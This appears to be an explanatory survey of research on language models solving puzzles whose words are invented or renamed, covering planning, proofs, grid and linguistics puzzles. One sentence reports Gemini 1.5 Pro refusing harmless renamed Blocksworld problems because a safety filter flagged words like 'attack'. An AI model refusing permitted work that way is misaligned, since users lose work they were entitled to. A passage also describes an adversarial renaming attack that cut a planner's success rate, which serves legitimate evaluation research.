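# Why language models fail on logic puzzles with invented words, and how that differs from failing on familiar ones

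## What an invented logic puzzle tests

A logic puzzle in invented words is a reasoning test whose key terms mean nothing outside the puzzle. A typical prompt contains a rule such as "if x blims y and y blims z, then x torks z", a few facts about who blims whom, and a question about two people who never appear in the same fact. Puzzle writers use invented words in the hope that anyone who answers correctly has to work from the rule and the facts.

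Researchers give these puzzles to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models are trained on so much human writing that they may answer an ordinary puzzle correctly from memory. This is hard to check directly. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) note in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* that the models remain largely opaque, so researchers mostly judge the models' reasoning by their responses to carefully designed prompts.

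An invented word, also called a nonce word or pseudoword, is one that a tester makes up for a single test and that has no meaning except what the prompt gives it. Inventing a word that suggests no meaning by itself takes some care. Several English words that begin with *gl-*, such as *glitter* and *glow*, relate to shining, and *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) cites evidence that such patterns guide people's judgments of words they have never encountered. The same study reports that language models show little of this sensitivity.

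### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single symbols. A common word like "enemy" is often one token, while "blims" is usually split into several. During training the model processes trillions of tokens. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes the training task as predicting the next token from the ones before it. The model answers a question the same way, predicting a token, adding it to the text, and predicting again from the longer text until the answer is complete.

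That loop leaves room for intermediate results. A chain of thought is the steps a model writes before its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* traces it to a prompting trick from 2022. Users who supplied worked examples, or just asked the model to "think step by step", got better answers to simple logic and maths problems. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first.

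Even a tidy chain of thought is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call it dangerous to treat one as a transcript of that process. One reason is an experiment from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University, which Quanta Magazine recounts. The researchers replaced a model's correct intermediate steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task.

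Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues point out that it may get worse with scale, because larger training sets are more likely to include the test and larger models are better at memorising it. Outsiders can rarely rule it out. "We don't know what it's been trained on," said Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). A puzzle whose words were invented after a model was trained cannot appear word for word in its training data, but the puzzle's structure can, which causes much of the confusion about "novel" puzzles.

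### One puzzle in four versions

Take five people. Ana is Bo's enemy, Bo is Cy's enemy, Cy is Dee's enemy and Dee is Eve's enemy. What is Ana to Eve? A relation rule states what follows when things stand in given relations, and this puzzle has two:

- If x is y's enemy and y is z's enemy, then x is z's friend (an enemy's enemy is a friend).
- If x is y's friend and y is z's enemy, then x is z's enemy (a friend's enemy is an enemy).

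Solving the puzzle requires composition, which means working out the relation between x and z from the relations between x and y and between y and z. Ana is Bo's enemy and Bo is Cy's enemy, so Ana is Cy's friend. Ana is Cy's friend and Cy is Dee's enemy, so Ana is Dee's enemy. Ana is Dee's enemy and Dee is Eve's enemy, so Ana is Eve's friend.

The same puzzle can use "blims" for "is the enemy of" and "torks" for "is the friend of", in both the rules and the facts. The facts are then that Ana blims Bo, Bo blims Cy, Cy blims Dee and Dee blims Eve. The same three steps show that Ana torks Cy, blims Dee and torks Eve. Researchers use the term "renaming", or "obfuscation", for replacing a problem's words or symbols while leaving its logical structure unchanged.

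Another way to make the puzzle unfamiliar is to keep the words and change a rule. For example, the new rule could be that an enemy's enemy is an enemy. Ana is then an enemy of Cy, and therefore of Dee, and therefore of Eve. The rule about friends never applies because nobody becomes a friend. If we also replace "is an enemy of" with "blims", the rule becomes "if x blims y and y blims z, then x blims z", and Ana blims Eve.

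| | Usual rule: an enemy's enemy is a friend | Changed rule: an enemy's enemy is an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar words | Ana is Eve's friend | Ana is Eve's enemy |
| Invented words | Ana torks Eve | Ana blims Eve |

### New words and new rules

The term "novel puzzle" is used loosely for three of these four cells, and memory plays a different role in each. The saying "the enemy of my enemy is my friend" is common in English text, so when a puzzle states the usual rule in familiar words, a solver could ignore the prompt's rules and answer from the saying. Replacing the familiar words with invented ones removes the cue for the saying, but the saying still gives the right answer. A solver who notices that "blims" behaves like "is the enemy of" can translate the puzzle into familiar words, solve it, and translate the answer back.

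Wu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in one of their own tests. They rewrote logic problems so that the premises went against common sense, for instance by replacing "dogs" with "headphones", but a model could reverse the swap and answer the original problem from memory. They contrast this with changes to the operation itself, such as adding in base 9 instead of base 10, where no simple swap of words restores the familiar problem.

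When the changed rule is stated in familiar words, the saying is just as easy to recall but gives the wrong answer. This makes it a small altered puzzle, meaning a well-known puzzle changed so that its remembered answer or method no longer applies. A model that fails here may be able to compose relations but not set aside what "enemy" usually implies. Such a failure would be a content effect, a change in reasoning accuracy caused by what a problem is about rather than by its logical form. Griffiths and colleagues note that world knowledge hinders judgments of logical validity in both humans and language models.

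Even the changed rule in invented words, which looks like the purest test of the four, can match a familiar relation. If "blims" means "is taller than" and "torks" means "is as tall as", both rules are true. If Ana is taller than Bo and Bo is taller than Cy, Ana is taller than Cy. If Ana is as tall as Bo and Bo is taller than Cy, Ana is also taller than Cy. The puzzle is then an everyday comparison of heights, and the rule was new only in relation to the word "enemy". How new a rule is to a model depends on the training text, and Wu and colleagues admit that nobody can be certain how rarely a given condition appears there. A puzzle writer who wants a set of rules that matches no familiar relation has to construct it deliberately.

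Familiar words also bring unstated premises. Someone might try to solve the original puzzle by reasoning that Ana is Cy's friend and Cy is Eve's friend, so Ana is Eve's friend. The last step assumes that a friend's friend is a friend, which the prompt doesn't state. Most people would assume it without noticing. With invented words, there is no such premise to supply, so it doesn't follow from "Ana torks Cy" and "Cy torks Eve" that Ana torks Eve. Some of the accuracy a model loses under renaming may come from missing background of this sort and have little to do with composition.

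The usual measure of the loss is the novelty gap, which is accuracy on the familiar version minus accuracy on the matched unfamiliar version, in percentage points. A model that solves 90% of the familiar items and 70% of the matched unfamiliar ones has a gap of 20 points. The gap is hard to interpret without knowing whether the words, the rules, or both changed. It also applies only to a specific model at a given date, since several recent models lose little or no accuracy when the words are renamed, while early ones often lost a lot.

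### What a right or wrong answer reveals

A model that answers that Ana is Eve's friend may have combined the four facts, or it may have produced the word that most often follows talk of enemies' enemies. It may also have counted the enemy links, because under the usual rules an even number always makes a friend and an odd number an enemy. With only two possible answers, a random guess would be right half the time.

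A model could also mix methods, for example by taking the rule from the saying rather than from the prompt and still applying it correctly link by link. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses chess as a test because it involves a similar mixture. Recall helps in known positions but is not enough in novel ones. Wu and colleagues found signs of both recall and reasoning in GPT-4's arithmetic. Its accuracy in base 10 and in other bases rose and fell together as the sums got easier or harder, which suggests a shared procedure. But as the numbers got longer, accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10, which suggests that memory was helping there. They concluded that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum".

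The changed rule can also produce false positives. "Enemy" is the only relation in the facts, so a model that merely repeats it will be right. A model that mistakenly applies the old saying at either of the first two steps will also be right, because the rule about friends turns the result back into "enemy" at the next step.

Mitchell uses Clever Hans as a cautionary tale for such cases. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out the answers to sums. He failed when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst kept him from seeing the person asking, because he had been picking up unconscious signals from people's faces.

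Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small neural networks to complete patterns. Each problem began with three arbitrary tokens in the pattern A-B-A or A-B-B, followed by two new tokens that the network had to complete in the same pattern. In some of the training data, each token only ever played one role, A or B, so a network could identify the pattern from the third token alone, without checking which earlier token it repeated. Networks trained on these data scored almost perfectly on new problems of the same kind. When Li and Webb swapped the tokens' roles but kept the rule the same, networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those with much larger vocabularies still succeeded. The two groups had reached near-perfect scores by different methods. Because these were small networks on a toy task, the result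 shows that this problem can occur, but not how often it does in commercial models.

Wrong answers are no easier to interpret. If a model answers "Ana blims Eve" when given the usual rule in invented words, it may have composed correctly and stopped one link short, since Ana does blim Dee. The same answer could come from a single slip at any of the three steps, from repeating the one relation in the facts, or from treating "blims" like "is taller than". Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, describe the general difficulty by distinguishing performance, which is what a system does on a given task, from competence, which is what its internal representations could support. A pattern matcher would be expected to perform erratically, but so would a system with an abstract ability that only some conditions bring out.

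### Two readings of the evidence

On one view, language models match patterns from their training data and succeed to the extent that a problem resembles those patterns. Kambhampati, a current proponent, told Quanta Magazine that his working hypothesis is "approximate retrieval", a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He holds that the chain of thought adds text to the model's input that makes a good continuation more likely, and that this text need not describe any reasoning. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) states more bluntly that a model that gets a syllogism right has predicted a probable sequence of tokens and has not executed a rule. The paper adds that accuracy drops sharply when synthetic nouns replace familiar ones, though the experiments it cites for this used models from before 2025.

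Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people, like language models, rely heavily on pattern matching. They gave everyday problems to 46 models and 142 people. Both groups did well when asked what happens to soup on a stove when Ali turns the stove on (it gets warmer), but badly when the soup was on a table (it gets colder). Inside the models, units that responded to specific content contributed more to the human-like answers than units that responded to abstract structure. However, the problems contained no stated rules, and the strongest models were less similar to people. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, compared with 71% for people, and their answers tracked human answers less closely.

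The competing view is that models have learned general procedures but apply them imperfectly. Griffiths and colleagues hold a cautious version of it. They argue that modern networks combine known elements in new ways about as well as people do when judged by the same standards, but that small changes in input can still cause errors and the statistics of the training data can interfere with systematic reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI was less cautious, telling Quanta Magazine that "the whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would."

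Evidence from inside the models supports this reading. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) replaced a network's internal representations with ones computed from an explicit formula. The formula pairs each element with its position, so in "cats chase dogs" it ties *cats* to the subject and *dogs* to the object. The replacement left behaviour largely unchanged in language models working on logic, arithmetic, code and language. Solving the invented puzzle requires this kind of structure, because without it "Ana blims Bo" and "Bo blims Ana" would be the same fact. A model that has this structure may still apply the wrong rule to it.

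The two camps agree on what models achieve but disagree about why models fail. When an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in May 2026, Kambhampati commented, "We are in wondrous times". Farajtabar and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on puzzles beyond a certain complexity. Kambhampati thinks the collapse marks the limit of the step-following that the models learned in training. Bubeck attributes it to a training quirk in now-obsolete models and says that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the quirk.

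Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, treat pattern recognition and stepwise reasoning as ends of a spectrum, and their argument fits the Ana puzzle well. After each composition, one short statement such as "Ana is Dee's enemy" contains everything the rest of the solution needs from the earlier steps. They show that when training text has this property, a model can learn the individual steps and chain them into solutions longer than any it has processed. This leaves the model far less to learn, because two relations allow more than a million different chains of 20 links but only four pairs to compose. When each token depends on a long stretch of earlier text, the models behave more like pattern recognisers. The researchers also trained a small model to solve equations and to write out the current equation frequently,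 which made it more accurate but also more fragile, because an error in one written equation carried over into the next.

If a model mostly retrieves, it should be more accurate on versions whose words and rules are common in its training data, and least accurate where the saying misleads. If it applies a general procedure with occasional slips, its accuracy should fall as the chain gets longer but be about the same on all four versions. Similar accuracy when only the words are renamed would be weak evidence of a general procedure, because the model could have translated them back. Similar accuracy when the rule changes but the words stay familiar would be stronger evidence, provided that repeating the one relation in the facts doesn't also give the right answer.

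## Known problems with their words replaced

The easiest way to make an unfamiliar puzzle is to rename everything in a familiar one. Researchers have done this with planning problems, proofs, grid puzzles and translation exercises, and compared each model's accuracy on the two versions. In the enemies puzzle, renaming changes "Ana is Eve's friend" to "Ana torks Eve" but keeps the usual rule.

### Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld

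Much of the evidence comes from planning problems, which give a starting state, a goal and a list of permitted actions. The solver has to find a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Blocksworld is the standard small example. In it, a hand that holds one block at a time can pick up a block from the table, put it down there, stack it on another block or unstack it. Each action has preconditions and effects. To pick up a block, the hand must be empty, the block must be on the table and nothing may be on top of it. Afterwards the hand is holding the block, and those three facts are no longer true.

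Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem under other names. A block with nothing on top of it is a "province", a block on the table is a "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", a block in the hand is in "pain", and a block on top of another "craves" it. The actions also have new names, and a later version uses random strings:

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| pick up | attack | u64y1a9apusmslxb |
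| put down | succumb | kip9uw781pv62umn |
| unstack | feast | wio5amhq7814n006 |
| stack | overcome | j4gv801gnu2it0yj |

In one problem, object b craves object c, and the goal is for c to crave b. The solution is to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c and overcome c from b. In plain terms, the hand lifts b off c, puts it on the table, picks up c and stacks it on b.

Early models could hardly solve familiar planning problems once the words were replaced. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reviewed two years of results on PlanBench, a set of planning tests that their group created in 2022. LLaMA 3.1 405B, the best ordinary model on plain Blocksworld, solved 62.6% of 600 problems with three to five blocks, but only five of the 600 when the words were replaced. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 54.8% to zero. A worked example in the prompt helped some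 models slightly, but no ordinary model reached 5% on the renamed problems, and the scores were no better than when the test first came out.

In September 2024 o1-preview, the first reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. The Mystery names might have been in its training data by then, so the researchers also tried new random strings, and o1-preview still solved 37.3%. They changed the prompt format at the same time, so the new names may not explain all of the drop from 52.8%. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in every version, in about a quarter of a second each.

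The Mystery names are English words, not invented ones, and their unhelpful meanings can interfere with solving the problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the renamed problems because its safety filter rated them as possibly dangerous, presumably due to words like "attack" and "pain".

### Larger tasks and newer models

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) makes the same comparison on much harder tasks, and its results now include Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026. It uses eight domains, or kinds of planning problem, from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They include Blocksworld; Sokoban, in which an agent pushes boxes onto goal squares; Miconic, in which a lift takes passengers to their floors; and Childsnack, in which a kitchen makes sandwiches for children, some of whom have allergies.

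The researchers generated 45 new tasks for each domain, 360 in all, to reduce the risk that the tasks had appeared in a model's training data. Their Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans have more than 1,000 steps. The usual PlanBench problems have at most five blocks and 16 steps.

Each model received a formal description of the task, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes, and had one attempt without tools. An automatic validator accepted a plan only if every action was legal and the goal was satisfied at the end. For the renamed version, the researchers replaced the name of every action, fact and object with a random string.

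| Model | Released | Solved, original names | Solved, random strings | Share of solved tasks lost | Novelty gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 157 | 93 | 41% | 17.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 205 | 152 | 26% | 14.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 161 | 142 | 12% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 233 | 203 | 13% | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 245 | 231 | 6% | 3.9 |

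The last two columns can give very different impressions. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost the same novelty gap, but GPT-4.1 lost its entire score, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept most of its score. A model with a low starting score cannot have a large gap, so the gap is best read alongside that score.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 renamed tasks, almost as many as the 234 solved by Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of the three conventional planners compared. Each planner had half an hour per task, and renaming makes no difference to any of them. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks under either set of names. Corrêa and colleagues think the leap from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 probably comes from training on problems that require reasoning.

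Each model attempted each task only once, so the results depend a good deal on chance. After renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks than before, Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more in Spanner, where an agent collects spanners to tighten nuts. Random strings are unlikely to make a task easier, so some of these gains are probably luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro's net loss of 14 tasks is small enough that it could also be partly luck. The losses of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 are much less likely to be luck, because both models did worse in all eight domains.

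### Recognising a problem from its structure

When a random string replaces an action's name, the rules still show what the action does. If something moves around a grid and can push objects but never pull them, the puzzle is probably Sokoban. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized puzzles from their rules. In its chain of thought, which users can read, it consistently identified four of the renamed domains: Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport and Floortile, in which robots paint a pattern on a floor. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Spanner or Rovers, in which vehicles explore a planet.

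This matters because a model that recognises Blocksworld can fall back on what it has learned about Blocksworld. With the random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a net loss of seven solved tasks in the four domains it recognised, from 104 to 97. It also lost seven in the four it never recognised, from 141 to 134, which is a slightly smaller proportion. Four of those were in Childsnack and one each in Miconic, Rovers and Spanner. If the model had coped with the random strings by using what it had learned about familiar domains, it should have lost much less in the ones it recognised.

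Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the model's planning ability isn't just a matter of remembering domains. Their results support this, although all eight domains come from a public competition, and a model can benefit from familiarity with a domain without naming it in its output. The results do rule out the simplest explanation, that the model translates the puzzle back into a known one and fails whenever it can't.

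Being able to translate the names doesn't guarantee success either. In 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the full dictionary for Mystery Blocksworld, which explained, for example, that "harmony" meant an empty hand. GPT-4 solved 10% of the problems with the dictionary, compared with about 35% of the plain problems.

DeepSeek-R1 had a different difficulty. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, tested it on a simple task in which an agent has to reach a particular object on a grid. When they replaced the names in the task with confusing ones, generated by a second language model they had trained to make planners fail, R1's success rate dropped from 97% to 29%. But when they asked R1 to work out what each name stood for, it got most of them right and then solved the translated tasks at a high rate.

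So R1 could interpret the names and could plan, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. It would be wrong to conclude from the 29% alone that R1 can't plan without familiar words. It failed to take the useful step of translating the names first unless it was told to.

### Keeping accuracy by working longer

Renaming lowers accuracy and also makes models reason for longer. o1-preview averaged 40 seconds per problem on plain Blocksworld, 83 with the Mystery names and 111 with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536, so it might have solved some of the missing 14 tasks with a higher limit. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, a much smaller reasoning model, typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a Mystery Blocksworld problem, far more than for the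 plain version.

The same pattern appears in mathematical proofs. The Natural Number Game teaches people to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Players start from a few axioms about the counting numbers and prove the facts of arithmetic one theorem at a time. The game suits renaming because a prompt can include all the definitions, earlier theorems and permitted proof steps that the solver needs.

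Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, scrambled the names of all the definitions, operators, axioms and theorems in the game. Of the six levels of scrambling, the lowest left the names alone, the next changed about 2% of characters, and the highest replaced the names completely. Five models tried each of the 68 theorems five times at every level, and the Lean software checked their proofs.

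GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became less accurate as the names became less readable. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model specialised in proofs, showed no statistically significant drop in accuracy. All five took significantly longer to answer.

The lack of a significant drop does not show that renaming had no effect. For GPT-5 the p-value was 0.086, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. If renaming had no effect, differences this large would still turn up about 9% of the time. With 68 theorems, the test could easily miss a modest loss. The extra time is also hard to interpret, because a random string usually breaks into more tokens than a word like "add", so a proof full of such strings takes longer to write even if the reasoning is no harder.

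Li found no case in which a model translated the scrambled names back into arithmetic or called the axioms by their usual name. This is surprising, because the counting numbers are at least as well known as Sokoban. The models may have worked from the given rules, or they may have recognised arithmetic without saying so. Li accepts that a stricter test would need axioms that don't describe any familiar subject. Half-scrambled names sometimes hurt performance more than fully scrambled ones, and Li suggests that a partly readable name may distract the model.

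### Famous grid puzzles

The concern in the planning and proof experiments is that a model has learned a type of problem. With a famous puzzle, it may have memorised the answer. The Zebra puzzle describes five houses in a row. Each house has its own colour, and the five residents all have different nationalities, pets, drinks and cigarettes. Clues such as "The Englishman lives in the red house" fix the whole arrangement, and the solver has to say who owns the zebra. Many websites print this puzzle and the closely related Einstein puzzle with their solutions.

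Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, made 19 variants of each puzzle for a benchmark called Mystery-Zebra. They first turned every clue into symbols, so that "The Swede keeps dogs as pets" became an equation between a nationality and a pet. They then replaced some of the items and turned the symbols back into English, using one fixed phrase for each category. Without replacements, the result was the original puzzle in new phrasing ("The swedish is the owner of the dog"). In other variants they replaced between one and five whole categories, for example putting hobbies in place of drinks. In the rest they kept the categories but changed the items, so that yellow might become azure.

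The models had to fill in a grid of 25 cells, and their score was the share of cells they got right. A solver that ignored the clues and put each item in a random position in its row would score 0.2 on average.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were nearly perfect on the original Einstein puzzle. Their scores fell as more categories changed, to close to 0.2 when all five had. DeepSeek-R1's scores held steady until two categories had changed and then became erratic. On the Zebra puzzle, R1 was the only model that scored significantly above chance once more than two categories had changed. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Individual scores are rough because each kind of replacement had only three versions per puzzle.

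R1's mistakes are the clearest sign of recall. When only some of the categories were new, R1 made errors only in the changed rows. The clues tie the rows together, so a solver working from the clues should make mistakes in both changed and unchanged rows. R1's errors are what one would expect from a model that recalls the published solution and guesses the rest.

Beyer and Reed also generated 4,250 new grid puzzles for comparison. The smaller open models they tested did about as well on the renamed classics as on new puzzles of the same size. Llama 3.3-70B, the best of them, scored 0.34 on new five-by-five puzzles. Renaming seems to have removed the help these models got from memory and left them at their usual low level. Beyer and Reed did not run the GPT models or R1 on the new puzzles, so we can't make the same comparison for them.

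Mystery-Zebra tests whether a model can solve the puzzle without recalling a particular text. It provides little evidence about invented words, because its replacements, such as "azure" and "hobbies", are ordinary vocabulary. A model that does well on grid puzzles only when it remembers them could fail this test and still handle nonsense words well.

The fixed phrasing may also have made the puzzles harder. In the original Zebra puzzle the green house is "immediately to the right" of the ivory one, but the rephrased clue only has "to the right". Beyer and Reed found that the GPT models often read such clues as "somewhere to the right", which rules out fewer arrangements. A model that remembers the solution can solve the puzzle despite a vague clue, but only when the items are familiar, so some of the fall in accuracy with new items may come from the ambiguity. The new phrasing did no harm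 by itself, though, since most models did better on the rephrased Zebra puzzle than on the original.

### Languages in a new spelling

The most careful renaming is in *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a test built from 82 problems in the UK's Linguistics Olympiad. In these competitions, school students receive phrases in a language they don't know, with translations, and have to work out enough of the grammar to translate new phrases. The puzzles need no outside knowledge, but a model that already knows some Welsh can skip the reasoning in a Welsh puzzle. *LingOly-TOO* therefore respells the languages and removes their names and other clues to their origin.

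Swapping letters at random would ruin many of these puzzles by breaking patterns like the one in the Turkish suffix meaning "without", whose vowel depends on the last vowel of the word before it. The suffix is -siz when that vowel is e or i, -suz when it is o or u, -süz when it is ö or ü, and -sız when it is a or ı.

*Evsiz* means "homeless" and *tuzsuz* means "without salt". Suppose we swap e with o and i with u. The two words become *ovsuz* and *tizsiz*, which no longer look like Turkish, but the suffix is still -suz after o or u and -siz after e or i. A solver can find the rule by the same steps. If we swapped only e and o, -siz would follow o or i and -suz would follow e or u. The rule would then look arbitrary, because the vowels in each pair would no longer be similar in sound.

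The researchers therefore wrote a separate set of permitted swaps for each problem. They did not change people's names or borrowed words that could help a solver, such as the Nepali *pēnsil*. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved every problem. With up to six respellings per problem, the test has 6,995 questions and answers. An answer counts only if it is exactly right.

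The best models scored about 0.59 on the original spellings and at most 0.48 on the new ones. GPT-5 had the top score, but its results varied between respellings of the same problem, and its score drops to 0.29 when only its worst result for each question counts. Reasoning helped a good deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 on the respelled problems with its thinking mode on and 0.30 with it off.

Several checks suggest that knowledge of the languages explains much of the difference. On the harder problems, respelling lowered scores more when the language had more speakers, and so probably more text in the training data. Scores fell by an average of 0.59 on the Japanese problem and 0.57 on the Italian one. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still scored 0.08 with the original spellings, for example by simply translating a sentence into Welsh, but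 only 0.02 with the new ones.

Memory of the published answers can't fully explain the drop in scores. The researchers also tested five problems from the 2025 competition before they were online, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. When the words were replaced, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on these problems fell from 0.25 to 0.15, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.16 to 0.09. The models may still have known something about the languages.

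Khouja and colleagues also ran a trial with 172 people, all of whom spoke only English and had a degree. Each person got one of six easier problems, in either the original or the new spelling. The average score was 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with the new one. The difference was significant at the usual 0.05 level in one statistical test (p = 0.041) but not in another (p = 0.059). The problems were very hard for these volunteers, and half of them did no better than guessing.

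The volunteers almost certainly didn't know the languages, so they had little knowledge to lose. The strange spelling seems to have put them off, and those who got it also tended to give up sooner. Their scores fell by 5.7 points. Models' scores on the same six problems fell by more, from 45% to 37% in the paper's main text and from 27.8% to 15.0% in its appendix. But if strangeness affects models about as much as people, it would account for somewhere between two-fifths and two-thirds of the models' loss, and lost knowledge only for the rest. According to the main text, reasoning models taken alone lost about as much as people did.

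### What a drop proves and what it leaves open

If replacing the words lowers a model's accuracy by more than chance would explain, and the puzzle's structure is unchanged, then the model's success on the original depended partly on the words. This is evidence that the model wasn't simply executing the rules in the prompt, as the planner Fast Downward does, but it doesn't show how the words helped.

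The familiar words may have been contributing facts. *Caliper* (2026) removed familiar words from two sets of questions about causes and consequences, and the accuracy of nine leading models fell by an average of 29.6 points on one set and 18.0 on the other. These drops are larger than any in the planning table, but the questions are of a different kind. If someone asks what happens when a glass falls on a stone floor, the word "glass" is part of the evidence, and nobody can answer if a nonsense word replaces it. A planning task states all its rules in the prompt, so renaming removes hints but no premises. A fall in accuracy on everyday questions is therefore much weaker evidence of poor reasoning than the same fall on a planning task.

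Some failures may be slips in handling the new names. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested models on the same 40 Blocksworld tasks with different shares of the names replaced. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 27 tasks with the original names, 25 with a quarter of the names replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three-quarters and 16 with all of them. The model always offered a plan, but more of its plans contained malformed actions or actions that the rules didn't allow at that point. An action whose name was not on the renamed list also counted as a failure. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a model that had the right plan in outline but miscopied one name from a model that had no plan at all.

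The size of a drop also depends on the task and on which new names the researchers choose. When Obadinma and Zhu used random English words, DeepSeek-R1's success rate on Blocksworld fell from 89% to 56%, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 92% to 44%. With the deliberately confusing names, the rates were only 33% and 40%, respectively. Random words had a much smaller effect on the task of reaching an object on a grid, where R1 went from 97% to 94% and o4-mini from 100% to 94%. Renaming one task once gives only one sample, and another set of names could give a noticeably different gap.

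A small drop in score is ambiguous too, because the model may have translated the new names back into the familiar ones. The best evidence so far that a model can solve these problems without translating comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored high with the original words, lost little when they were replaced, and did no worse in the domains it never identified.

None of the planning, proof, grid or language tests described here includes a model released since summer 2026. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a benchmark on mock politeness, includes some more recent models. It gave the characters in 170 scenes new names and left the dialogue and relationships unchanged. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8-Max and two other models lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average. The questions were about social situations, and the models answered with thinking mode off, a setting that made Claude 3.7 Sonnet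 considerably worse on the language puzzles. The result shows that names can still affect recent models when they answer without thinking mode, but not how the same models would do on a renamed logic puzzle with time to reason.

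## Invented operators and relations defined in the prompt

Renaming a known problem doesn't change its rules. Other tests define a rule in the prompt under a made-up name and ask the model to apply it, much as the enemies puzzle does with "blims" and "torks". Most of these names stand for old, well-documented rules, so a model that does well may still be relying partly on memory.

### Invented categories

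Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, introduced PrOntoQA, an early test of this kind. Each question is built on a chain of categories. In the version with familiar words, the prompt might state that Fae is a cat, that every cat is a carnivore and that no carnivore is herbivorous, then ask whether "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. The fictional version replaces the cats with made-up creatures such as the "wumpus". A third version keeps real names but shuffles the hierarchy at random, so the prompt may state that all mammals are cats.

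Saparov and He ran the test on several versions of GPT-3 in September 2022, and only text-davinci-002 did better than chance. With made-up words, it did well on proofs of one or three steps, but its accuracy fell to chance at five steps when the prompt listed the rules in the opposite order from the proof. On the true hierarchy its accuracy was much higher and didn't drop between three steps and five, because the model could skip steps whose conclusions it already knew. When the statements used real names but were false, it did slightly worse than with made-up words. Its advantage on the true hierarchy therefore seems to have come from knowing the facts, and hardly at all from recognising the words.

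Every question has a single proof in a fixed format, so a program could check the model's steps as well as its answers. In the five-step fictional problems, 93.2% of the steps followed strictly from the rules. The usual first mistake was a valid step that didn't help answer the question, such as proving that Fae is a mammal when the question is about her diet. The model could apply a rule about wumpuses, but it had trouble choosing which rule to use when several applied at once.

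PrOntoQA invents only the categories, and words like "every" keep their usual meanings. *KOR-Bench* (2024) introduces new symbols for operations and defines them by combining or adjusting ordinary mathematical operations.

### Familiar logic under new names

Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, do the same with logical operators. An operator such as AND takes two values, each True or False, and returns one. A truth table defines it completely by listing the result for each of the four possible pairs. Their Novel Operator Test has four standard operators: AND, OR, IF-THEN, and XOR, which returns True when exactly one of the two values is True. It also has five with made-up names:

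| Operator | True, True | True, False | False, True | False, False | "A (operator) B" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIF | False | True | False | False | A and not B |
| TARN | False | False | False | True | neither A nor B |
| QUEX | True | True | False | True | if B, then A |
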